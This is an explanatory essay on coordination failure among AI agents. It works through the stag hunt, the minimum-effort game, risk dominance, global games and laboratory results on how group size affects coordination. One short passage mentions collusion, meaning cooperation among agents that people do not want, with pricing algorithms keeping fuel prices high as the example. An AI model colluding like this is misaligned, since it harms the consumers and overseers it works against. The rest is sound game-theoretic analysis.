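# Why coordination among many AI agents may fail as group size grows

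## Coordination games and what counts as coordination failure

In game theory and economics, a coordination failure occurs when a group ends up with a worse result even though every member would have preferred an available better one and none would have gained by departing from it. Economists have used the idea to model teamwork and slumps in demand. Researchers now ask whether groups of AI agents fail in the same way.

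Suppose a company assigns forty AI agents to move a large program to a new database. Each agent handles one module, and the new version runs only if every agent rewrites its module. Rewriting takes most of an agent's computing budget. An agent can instead use that budget for small repairs to the old version, which have some value whatever the other agents do. If all forty rewrite, every agent gets a better result than it could from repairs. If thirty-nine rewrite and one does repairs, the thirty-nine have wasted their budgets. An agent that must choose before it sees the others' choices may well prefer repairs simply because it doubts that all of the other thirty-nine will rewrite, even if it is unselfish and understands the payoffs.

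The agents are mostly LLM agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses actions, often with tools, memory and messages from other agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) usually reserves the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but concedes that the boundary is not always clear. Groups of such agents are now an ordinary product. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a documentation page for its Antigravity programming tool, describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. Some experiments are far larger, and *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes one with 1,000 agents. The benefit of adding agents is disputed. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026)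 calls multi-agent systems hard to get working because each added agent changes the system's budget and complexity, and *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) doubts that swarms will bring dramatic gains in capability.

### Equilibria and the stag hunt

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's result, called a payoff, depends on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a coordination game, each player does best by matching or complementing what the others do, so there are several Nash equilibria.

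Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, notes that in coordination games as economists usually model them, the players' interests agree closely enough that every efficient outcome (one where no player can do better without another doing worse) is an equilibrium. There is therefore no incentive problem in the usual sense. But game theorists mostly test an equilibrium by asking whether players would stick to it if they already expected it, and in a coordination game more than one equilibrium passes this test. A player can know the rules and all the payoffs and still not know what the others will do, which game theorists call strategic uncertainty.

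The best-known example is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer while a hare runs by within reach of one of them. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives payoffs for two hunters. Hunting hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. Hunting stag is worth 4 to each if both do it, and 0 to a hunter who does it alone. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant with these payoffs, because a hunter who wrongly predicts the other's choice loses only 1 by hunting hare but 3 by hunting stag.

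Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume, who also made an early claim about group size. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can easily know the other's mind and each sees that the project collapses if he doesn't do his part. He thought it "difficult, and indeed impossible" for a thousand people to do the same.

In some stag hunts, called threshold games, the risky action succeeds once a set number or share of the players take it, so a few absentees do no harm. The forty agents with their database face the strictest version, in which the project fails if even one agent doesn't take part.

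### The minimum-effort game

Economists study that strict version with more than two levels of effort. In the minimum-effort game, or weakest-link game, everyone's return depends on the lowest effort in the group. The classic experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Their players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, who sat mostly in groups of 14 to 16 and chose a whole number from 1 to 7 at the same time, without talking. After each round they learned the lowest number anyone had chosen. As Crawford sets it out, each player earned, in dollars:

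payoff = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

The 0.60 only keeps payoffs from going negative. Each unit of effort costs the member who exerts it 10 cents, and each unit added to the group's minimum effort earns every member 20 cents.

Each player earns 0.60 + 1.40 − 0.70 = 1.30 if everyone chooses 7, and 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70 if everyone chooses 1. If one player chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1, the player at 7 earns 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.70 = 0.10, and the player at 1 still earns 0.70. The table shows payoffs for the odd-numbered efforts, calculated by the same rule. A dash marks a case that cannot occur, since the group's lowest effort is never above a player's own.

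| Own effort | Lowest is 1 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.10 | – |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

The group is in equilibrium whenever all members choose the same effort level. If everyone chooses 4, a player who drops alone to 3 saves 10 cents of effort but lowers the minimum by one, which costs that player 20 cents, for a net loss of 10 cents. A player who rises alone to 5 pays 10 cents more without raising the minimum, and so also loses 10 cents. The same is true at every level, except that nobody can go below 1 or above 7. When efforts differ, the group is not in equilibrium, because anyone above the minimum can cut back to it and save money. The game therefore has exactly seven equilibria in which players choose a definite number, and each step up from one to the next pays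 every player 10 cents more.

Players therefore agree on which shared effort level is best, yet the large groups in the experiment quickly moved towards the lowest one. Crawford interprets the game as a model of a team whose members share its output equally, where the lowest effort limits output and any effort above it is wasted. The payoff rule doesn't depend on the number of players, so group size can only change the chance that somebody chooses a low effort.

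*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tests LLM agents on nearly the same game. Ten agents each choose an effort from 0 to 10 and earn twice the group's minimum minus their own effort, so the ratio of benefit to cost is two to one, as in 1990. Each agent earns 10 if all ten choose 10, and nothing if all choose 0. An agent that chooses 10 when the group's minimum is 0 loses 10, whereas such a player in the 1990 game did not end up below zero. By the argument above, every common effort level from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium, including 10. The paper's summary of the game is therefore too narrow in giving 0 as the Nash outcome and 10 as the efficient one.

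### Problems that look similar

Many groups do badly for reasons other than coordination failure. A useful check is whether a player who is certain that all the others will do their part would still want to do something else. In the minimum-effort game, the player would not, because dropping from 7 to 1 while everyone else stays at 7 cuts the player's earnings from 1.30 to 0.70.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In the version Skyrms uses, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. Free riding on a public good follows the same logic in larger groups. Suppose ten players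 can each put a dollar into a pot, which the organiser triples and divides equally among them. Each contributed dollar returns only 30 cents to its owner, so each player does best to keep the dollar and still take a share of what the others contribute. Reassuring players that the others will cooperate does not help, because they still have the same reason to defect.

A prisoner's dilemma can become a coordination game, however, when the same players meet again. Skyrms supposes that after every round there is a 0.6 chance of another, and allows only two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then always defect. Over the whole run, two conditional cooperators get 7.5 each and two constant defectors get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 4. Neither player gains by leaving mutual cooperation (7 is less than 7.5) or mutual defection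 (4 is less than 5), so the repeated game is a stag hunt. To classify the game a real group of agents is playing, we therefore need to know whether they expect to deal with each other again, as well as the payoffs of a single exchange.

Threshold games can also combine doubt about what others will do with free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses supporters of a candidate who each find voting a nuisance. In one equilibrium, nobody votes. In another, just enough supporters vote to win, and the rest benefit without voting. A supporter who cannot tell how many others will vote may conclude that one more vote would be either futile or unnecessary.

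In pure matching problems, by contrast, the equilibria are equally good. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same, and coordination fails when the group settles on neither. Hammond and colleagues tested two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, in simulated scenes where they had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One copy was trained on US rules (pull right) and the other on Indian rules (pull left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the experimenters deliberately gave the copies conflicting rules, the result shows how badly incompatible habits can interact, but not how often agents will have them.

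Agents can also converge without any reward for agreeing, as those Öz describes began to do when choosing between two meaningless options. This is consensus, meaning that agents hold the same value or follow the same convention, whether or not it is the best one. Easy agreement in such a setting does not show that the agents could move from effort 1 to effort 7, where the first agent to raise its effort gets a lower payoff.

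In a stag hunt, each extra hunter makes joining more attractive to the rest. Congestion has the opposite effect. Each extra entrant on a crowded road or in a small market makes joining less attractive, so players want to do what the others are not doing. In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995) had 20 people repeatedly decide whether to enter a market whose capacity they all knew. Individuals behaved very differently from one another, yet coordination quickly emerged in the total number of entrants. The AI agents in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also compete for a limited resource, and there the stronger models could make the collective outcome worse. Doubt about whether others will join does not explain this failure, since if anything too many agents join.

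### Coordination failure, miscoordination and conflict

In *When and Why?*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) note that "coordination failure" can mean either that a group reaches no equilibrium or that it reaches an equilibrium worse than the payoff-dominant one. In the broad sense, the term covers both. Thirty-nine agents rewriting while one does repairs is a failure of the first kind, and all forty doing repairs is a failure of the second.

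Kets, Kager and Sandroni (2022), in *The Value of a Coordination Game*, use "coordination failure" only for the worse equilibrium and "miscoordination" for cases where the players' choices do not match. They separate the two for a practical reason: fixing one can cause the other. In their two-player model of investment, a subsidy can be large enough to end a state in which nobody invests but too small to make both players certain to invest. One player then sometimes invests alone. If the payoff from investing alone is low enough, both players are worse off on average than when nobody invested.

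Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" more widely, for a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective. It is one of three ways they say groups of AI agents can fail, along with conflict and collusion. They define conflict as any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that leaves a mutual gain unused, which includes overusing a shared resource as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as pricing algorithms keeping fuel prices high. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but conflict and collusion may get worse.

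Hammond and colleagues allow for miscoordination where interests overlap substantially without being identical, and the minimum-effort game fits that description because all its players agree on the best equilibrium. It does not fit neatly into their first category, pure common interest, which requires identical preferences over outcomes. In the 1990 game each player pays for its own effort, so a player who earns 0.10 from an outcome and one who earns 0.70 would not rank that outcome alike.

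A single company that runs all the agents can give them one shared goal, but this does not eliminate the bad equilibria. Suppose ten agents play by the 1990 rule and each cares only about the group's total earnings. If all ten choose 7, an agent that drops to 6 saves 10 cents but costs the group 2 dollars, so it stays at 7. If all ten choose 1, an agent that moves to 2 alone leaves the minimum unchanged and reduces the total by 10 cents, so it stays at 1. The shared goal makes choosing a lower number than the others far more costly, and even a small chance that the others will move up gives an agent more reason to do so than before. But all seven equilibria remain, including the one where every agent chooses 1.

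## Risk dominance, strategic uncertainty and the arithmetic of group size

Group size changes neither the payoff rule nor the equilibria of the minimum-effort game. To explain why large groups might do worse, game theorists therefore need a way to predict which equilibrium a group will reach. They have several methods, whose predictions largely agree for two players but differ for larger groups.

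### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and security

The most optimistic prediction is that players reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The most cautious, called security, is that each player takes the maximin action, the one whose worst possible payoff is highest. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988).

In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by departing from it alone. In Skyrms's stag hunt, hunting hare yields 3, hunting stag together yields 4 each, and hunting stag alone yields 0. A hunter who departs alone loses 1 from the stag equilibrium and 3 from the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 and 9, and hare is risk-dominant. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal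 would also choose hare, since stag then yields 2 on average and hare yields 3.

If hare is instead worth only 1, the losses swap and the products become 9 for stag and 1 for hare, so stag is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Hare is still the secure action, because its worst payoff is 1 and stag's is 0. Risk dominance therefore selects the secure action when hare is worth 3 and the payoff-dominant one when hare is worth 1.

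Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, rescale the payoffs of all such games so that the risky action yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the safe action yields x. For a player who cares only about average payoffs, x is also the lowest chance of success at which the risky action is worth taking. In Skyrms's game, x is 0.75. With two players, the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant whenever x is above one half.

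Van Damme and Carlsson also offer a bet to anyone who finds payoff dominance obvious. You win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. The best equilibrium is for both of you to accept, but x is 0.9, and they believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

### How much confidence a larger group requires

Suppose the players in the 1990 minimum-effort game can choose only 7 or 1. Choosing 1 always earns 0.70. Choosing 7 earns 1.30 if all the others choose 7, and 0.10 if anyone does not. If P is the probability that all the others choose 7, then choosing 7 earns on average

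0.10 + 1.20 × P

which equals 0.70 when P is 0.5. A player should therefore choose 7 if it is at least as likely as not that everyone else will. That holds for any number of players.

But P itself depends heavily on the number of players. If there are n players, and each of the others chooses 7 independently with probability q, then P is q multiplied by itself n − 1 times. For P to reach one half, q must be at least

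0.5^(1/(n − 1))

The table shows what this requires, and what happens to a player whose confidence in each of the others stays at 0.95.

| Players | Confidence needed in each other player | Chance that all the others choose 7, if q = 0.95 | Average earnings from choosing 7, if q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| 15 | 0.952 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | practically 0 | 0.10 |

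With one partner, a player can be quite unsure and still do well to choose 7. With 14 others, about the number in the Texas experiment, 95 percent confidence in each of them is not quite enough. The largest doubt a player can have about each of the others and still do well to choose 7 falls almost in inverse proportion to group size. It is about 5 percent with 15 players, 0.7 percent with 100 and 0.07 percent with 1,000.

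The other players can make the same calculation. If everyone in a group of 15 starts out 95 percent confident in each of the others, everyone has a reason to choose 1, and the initial confidence turns out to be misplaced. According to Crawford, to avoid this a player must think the case for high effort so obvious that all the others will probably find it obvious to everyone. If each player independently has some chance of missing the case, a large group is more likely to contain someone who does, even though the case itself is no weaker.

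Neither payoff dominance nor security can produce an effect of group size, because payoff dominance leads to 7 and security leads to 1 in groups of any size.

The formula holds only when players choose independently. If the others were all certain to make the same choice as each other, P would equal q regardless of group size. This matters for agents built on the same model, because they may choose alike.

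### The potential function

A group-size effect can also be derived without referring to confidence. Some games have a potential function, a single number for the whole group that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) cites a result by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley that in these games, the Nash equilibria in which no player randomizes are the points where no single player's move can raise the potential. When there are several such points, we can compare them to find which has the highest potential.

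The minimum-effort game has a potential. Let a be the benefit to each player of one more unit of minimum effort, and b the cost of a unit of one's own effort. The potential is

a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (sum of all efforts)

If one player changes effort, the first term changes by that player's change in benefit and the second by that player's change in cost. When all n players choose the same effort e, the potential is (a − nb) × e. This is largest at the highest effort if nb is less than a, and at the lowest effort if nb is more than a.

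With the 1990 values, a is 20 cents and b is 10 cents. For two players, the potential is the same at every common effort, so the test doesn't select one. For three or more players, it selects effort 1. For the test to select the highest effort in a group of 15, a unit of effort would have to cost less than one and a third cents.

The potential includes every player's cost but only one player's share of the benefit, because a player deciding alone ignores what a higher minimum is worth to the others. It therefore differs from the group's total earnings, which are highest at 7 for any number of players.

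Agents that all care about the group's total do take that into account, which greatly reduces the effect of group size on the confidence they need but doesn't remove it. For them the potential is the group's total, which is always highest when everyone chooses effort 7. Such an agent should choose 7 over 1 if the chance that all the others do so is at least 1/(2n), instead of one half. This requires a confidence of about 0.78 in each of the others in a group of 15, rising to about 0.95 in a group of 100 and 0.992 in a group of 1,000.

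### When a larger group helps

This arithmetic assumes that one agent's low effort ruins the result for everyone. In a threshold game, which can succeed even if some agents don't contribute, a larger group may be safer.

The table compares two projects, one that succeeds if at least 80 percent of the other players join and one that needs all of them.

| Other players | Chance that each joins | Chance that all join | Chance that at least 80% join |
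|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.00003 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.7 | practically 0 | 0.02 |

As a group grows, the share of players who join varies less by chance and settles close to q, the probability that each player joins. Adding players makes success more likely if q is above the threshold, the share needed for success, and less likely if q is below it. A weakest-link project needs every player to join, so adding players makes failure more likely whenever q is below 100 percent. Whether a larger group helps or hurts therefore depends on the aggregation rule, which turns individual choices into a group result.

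The effect of group size also depends on whether the threshold is a share of the group or a fixed number. If a project needs eight volunteers regardless of group size, and each person joins independently with probability 0.7, its chance of success rises from 0.38 with ten people to more than 0.99 with twenty.

The group size that matters here is the number of agents whose choices jointly determine one result, which can be much smaller than the population. Crawford compares two versions of a stag hunt in which each player chooses effort 1 or 2. In one, players meet in random pairs, and effort 2 pays better as long as more than half the population chooses it. In the other, the whole population plays a single game together, and effort 2 is the worse choice if even one other player chooses effort 1. The two-player calculation therefore applies to a thousand agents that work in pairs, and the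 thousand-player calculation applies only if one result depends on all of them.

### Global games

The confidence formula gives the minimum q a player needs, but not the q the player should expect. The theory of global games is an attempt to derive that expectation from the game itself, by assuming that players observe the payoffs with a slight error.

Yildiz's lecture slides *Global Games* use a simple investment game with two players. If both invest, each gets θ. A player who invests alone gets θ − 1, and a player who does not invest gets 0. If both know θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria in which neither player randomizes: both invest, or neither does. In a second version of the game, each player instead has a private estimate of θ that is right on average but slightly off.

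1. A player whose reading is below 0 does not invest, because investing loses money on average even if the other player invests.
2. Take a player whose reading is just above 0. The other player's reading is about equally likely to be lower or higher. If it is lower, it is probably below 0, and the other player stays out. The chance that the other invests is therefore not much more than one half, and investing loses about 0.50 on average. This player stays out too.
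3. Both players can work this out, so the range of readings at which nobody invests has grown. The same argument applies at its new upper edge, and goes on applying until the reading reaches 0.5, where a half chance of a partner is just enough.
4. A player whose reading is above 1 always invests, and the same argument runs downwards from there to 0.5.

The players therefore invest if their reading is above 0.5, the point at which investing becomes risk-dominant, and stay out if it is below. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved the general result for games with two players and two actions. As the error approaches zero, players who repeatedly rule out inferior actions must play the risk-dominant equilibrium.

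Van Damme and Carlsson extend the argument to stag hunts with n players, each of whom has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the safe payoff x, as hunters might when judging how many hares are in the forest. The result depends on the player exactly at the switching point, who would join the stag hunt if x looked any lower and take the safe payoff if it looked any higher. Because all the errors are drawn from the same distribution, this player's estimate is equally likely to have any rank among the n. The others join if their estimates are lower, so the number who join is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1.

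If the hunt succeeds only when everyone joins, a hunter who joins has a 1/n chance of success, because that is the chance that all the others join. Hunters therefore join only if x is below 1/n, which is 1/2 for two hunters and 1/100 for a hundred. In the minimum-effort game, x equals b/a, so the condition is again that nb is less than a.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, apply the method to threshold games with very many players. At the switching point, a player regards every share of joiners from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If success is worth 1, players therefore join only when the cost of joining is below 1 minus the threshold, which is 0.20 when 80 percent must join. Group size hardly matters here, since the chance at the switching point that at least 80 percent of the others join is about 0.27 with 10 others and 0.21 with 100.

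These figures differ from those in the table above because the players know less. In the table, a player knows the probability q that each of the others will join. At the switching point of a global game, a player has no idea what q is and has to average over every value from 0 to 1. For a weakest-link project, the average probability that all the others join is 1/n, which falls as the group grows, but far more slowly than 0.95^(n − 1).

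Morris and Shin begin with a thought experiment by the economist Lawrence Summers. Investors have each lent $10 to a shaky borrower. Those who stay earn $1 if the borrower survives and lose the $10 if not, while those who withdraw break even. If a single withdrawal would bankrupt the borrower, Summers expected the investors to run, because someone would reason that someone else would be cautious. If the borrower could survive a third of them withdrawing, he thought the good equilibrium, in which everyone stays, was much more robust. Morris and Shin find that in their model the investors run in this case too. Because the borrower needs two thirds of them to stay, they would stay only if the cost of staying, measured as the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain, were below one third. Here it is 10/11. The borrower's ability to survive some withdrawals makes staying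 safer, but not enough to offset a possible loss ten times the possible gain.

They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's phrase "reverberant doubt" to describe how a small doubt grows as players think about each other's doubts. In their model, this doubt persists even when the errors in players' information become vanishingly small. Everyone then knows the payoffs almost perfectly, but the player at the switching point is still just as unsure what the others will do.

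With more than two players, however, global games and Harsanyi and Selten's own theory no longer agree. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four rules, which differ in what a player believes about the others:

- In Werner Güth's rule, the others all act alike.
- Harsanyi and Selten have each of the others join independently with probability 1 − x, so a costlier risk makes others less likely to take it.
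- Güth and B. Kalkofen have each of the others in effect toss a fair coin.
- In a global game, every number of joiners is equally likely.

The next table applies their formulas to a project that needs everyone. It shows the highest safe payoff at which players would still take the risk.

| Players | Güth | Harsanyi and Selten | Güth and Kalkofen | Global game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
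| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.03 | practically 0 | 0.01 |

Group size has a strong effect under three of the four rules. It has none under Güth's, which van Damme and Carlsson find somewhat counterintuitive and Güth acknowledged as a possible defect. The disagreement is about how strongly the other players' choices are correlated.

The global-games result also depends on the kind of error. Van Damme and Carlsson consider hunters who know the payoffs exactly, but who may each independently meet a hare too tempting to pass up. If this happens to each hunter with probability ε, an equilibrium in which the untempted hunters go for the stag survives as long as (1 − ε)^(n − 1) is at least x, which is the confidence formula with 1 − ε in place of q. If x is 0.5 and ε is 1 percent, the condition holds for groups of up to 69 hunters. Hunters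 can therefore cooperate at values of x that would rule out cooperation in the global game, but this isn't guaranteed, because the equilibrium in which everyone hunts hare may also survive.

Morris and Shin likewise find that several equilibria return when players' costs vary independently around an average that everyone knows. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that a single outcome remains as errors shrink toward zero in a much wider class of games, with any number of players and actions. But which outcome remains can depend on fine details of the errors.

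For some machines, the errors are real and measurable. Vasconcelos and Touri (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination under Poisson Observations*, note that engineers have used global games to model how robots divide up tasks and how radios share a channel. They analyse agents whose sensors count random events, and find equilibria in which each agent acts when its count is above or below a fixed cut-off. Researchers could check whether the errors in such sensors are of the kind the theory needs. It is much less clear what would correspond to a noisy reading for software agents that all have the same written instructions.

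### Stochastic stability

Global games require long chains of reasoning about what others think, but risk dominance also emerges in models whose players hardly reason at all. Two such models, which Goeree and Holt class as evolutionary, appeared in 1993 in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and *The Evolution of Conventions* by Peyton Young. Players mostly respond to what others did recently and occasionally make mistakes. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare.

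In a simplified example, ten hunters with Skyrms's original payoffs meet in random pairs. In each round, they choose whatever would have done best against the previous round's mix of choices. Hunting stag does best if more than three quarters of them hunted stag in the previous round, which means at least eight of the ten. Each hunter also has a 1 percent chance per round of making the opposite choice.

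If all ten are hunting stag, three mistakes in the same round are enough to make everyone switch to hare, which happens about once in 9,000 rounds. If all ten are hunting hare, it takes eight simultaneous mistakes to make everyone switch to stag, which happens about once in 200 trillion rounds. The population will therefore spend nearly all its time hunting hare, and the imbalance grows as mistakes become rarer. This is because the stag equilibrium tolerates fewer mistakes, which is also why hare is risk-dominant.

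The number of mistakes needed to move between high and low effort becomes more lopsided when a whole group plays the minimum-effort game together. Suppose n players, with n at least three, choose between efforts of 7 and 1. One player's mistake is enough to move the group from 7 to 1, but at least n − 1 players must err upwards to move it from 1 to 7, which is 14 mistakes in a group of 15.

This count treats every mistake as equally likely. In log-linear learning, the model that Wang and colleagues use, players are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more money, so stability depends on the total loss from the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. Per unit of effort, the one player who abandons high effort loses a − b, while the n − 1 players who must abandon low effort lose b each. High effort is harder to leave if a − b is greater than (n − 1)b, which is the same as the potential-function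 condition. If effort costs 1 cent a unit instead of 10, then for a group of 15, a − b is 19 cents and (n − 1)b is 14 cents, so high effort is stochastically stable even though a single mistake can break it up.

Wang and colleagues study agents on a network who play a stag hunt with each of their neighbours and add up the payoffs. They find that, in the long run, the network is more likely to be perfectly coordinated when agents have more neighbours. An agent with many neighbours has more at stake in each choice, so it errs less often. Extra connections don't have the effect that extra members have in a minimum-effort game, because no single neighbour can ruin the total. But extra connections don't change which action is risk-dominant. If attempting the joint task lowers an agent's payoff by more than half of what success adds, the game's potential is highest when nobody attempts it, however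 many neighbours the agents have.

### Doubts about risk dominance as a prediction

Harsanyi and Selten's full theory ranks payoff dominance above risk dominance, so they did not expect risk dominance to decide a stag hunt. Van Damme and Carlsson report that Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification for this ranking was questionable. One argument for the ranking comes from Thomas Schelling's work on tacit bargaining. Players know that they would agree on the best equilibrium if they could meet, so they can reach the same conclusion without meeting. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one, when the problem is how separate individuals should decide. This is a good reply for strangers, but a weaker one for players who have some reason to think that the others reason just as they do.

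The shift described by the evolutionary argument can take too long to matter in large populations. Ten hunters take about 9,000 rounds to switch from stag to hare. With 100 hunters and the same error rate, 26 of them must err in the same round, which happens about once in 3 × 10^28 rounds, longer than any real population will last. When players meet in pairs, a large population that starts out hunting stag could therefore keep doing so for any practical length of time, and its history would then be a better guide to its behavior than risk dominance.

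In the minimum-effort game, if each of 15 players at effort 7 has a 1 percent chance of dropping to 1 in each round, at least one player drops in about 14 percent of rounds. With 100 players, this happens in about 63 percent of rounds. A large group whose players simply respond to the last round should therefore fall to low effort within a few rounds, much as the groups in Texas did, and after that it has almost no chance of climbing back by accident.

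## What happens to human groups as they grow

Few players in the Texas experiment began with low effort. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) compares their first choices with Harsanyi and Selten's predictions. In the large groups, 31 percent of players opened with 7, the payoff-dominant choice, and only 2 percent opened with 1, the choice that risk dominance selects. Players choosing at random would have picked each number about 14 percent of the time. Risk dominance therefore predicted the players' first choices very poorly, although it was a good predictor of where their groups finished.

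### The 1990 experiment

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran seven groups of 14 to 16 students under the payoff rule described earlier. A student could earn between about $6 and $35 in a typical two-hour session, which was a good reason to think about the choices. Only two percent of the roughly 105 students, or about two people, chose 1 in the first round, so most of the groups had nobody at 1. But Weber reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that the minimum was 1 in all seven groups after the third round.

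Individual players' choices fell more slowly than the group minimum. Crawford reports that 72 percent of players had reached 1 by the tenth round. The others were still paying for effort that earned them nothing, because someone in their group always chose 1.

Several of the groups then played five more rounds in which effort was free, so a player who chose 7 could never earn less than by choosing a lower number, whatever the others did. In the first of these rounds 84 percent of players chose 7, and by the fifth 96 percent did. When the experimenters restored the cost of 10 cents per unit, the same players lowered their choices again, and 84 percent of them reached 1 within five rounds, even though they had just seen their groups do much better.

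Even when effort was free, the minimum in some groups may have been below 7. If 15 players each independently choose 7 with probability 0.96, all 15 choose it only 54 percent of the time.

Finally, some of these students played in pairs, with effort costing 10 cents again. When they kept the same partner throughout, 90 percent of them reached 7 within seven rounds. By Weber's count, 12 of the 14 fixed pairs reached the best equilibrium. When they had a new partner every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

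Both versions involve two players and the same payoffs, so a small group was not enough to ensure success. But a player with a fixed partner can treat a high choice as an investment. Suppose both partners are choosing 1. If one switches to 7, that player earns 60 cents less per round while the other stays at 1, and 60 cents more per round than at the start once the other follows. One round of success therefore makes up for the loss from one round of waiting. When partners change every round, most of the benefit of persuading someone to choose 7 goes to that person's later partners.

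A later experiment by Clark and Sefton, which Devetag and Ortmann describe, supports this explanation. In a two-player stag hunt, 60 percent of players with a fixed partner took the risky action in the first round, compared with 30 percent of players whose partners would change. The players had no earlier rounds to learn from, so the difference must come from the expectation of meeting again.

The pairs in Texas always played last, so practice may have helped them. But practice had not helped the large groups when the cost of effort returned, and Camerer and Knez later got the same result with other fixed pairs.

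### Groups of two to sixteen

Weber collected results from several experiments that used versions of the same game with seven effort levels. The table shows each group's lowest choice in the fifth round.

| Players | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 2 to 6 | Minimum of 1 | Most common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (fixed pairs) | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% | 7 |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% | 1 |
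| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

Nearly all of the decline happens between two players and six. Groups of three are the least predictable, with fifth-round minimums at almost every level from 1 to 7. Weber's own five groups of 12 played for 12 rounds and none coordinated above 1, which is consistent with the bottom of the table. Devetag and Ortmann list several more experiments in which groups of 6 to 14 ended the same way.

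The rows for eight and nine players cover only seven groups in total, and the studies differ in location and in some details of the payoffs. Those differences seem unlikely to explain a fall from 86 percent to zero. A more important limitation is that players could not choose a number below 1. Groups of 15 had already reached 1, so a group of 1,000 could not have done worse, and the experiments cannot show whether a group that large would be harder to bring back to higher choices.

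### The minimum rule and the median rule

To find out whether numbers alone do the damage, one can keep the group large and change the rule that combines the players' choices. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, did this by making payoffs depend on the group's median, the choice in the middle when all choices are put in order. Their groups usually had nine players. In the main version each player earned, in dollars:

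payoff = 0.60 + 0.10 × (median effort) − 0.05 × (own effort − median effort)²

As before, players do best when they match, and there are seven equilibria, each paying everyone 10 cents more than the one below it. But if eight of the nine players make the same choice, the ninth cannot change the median.

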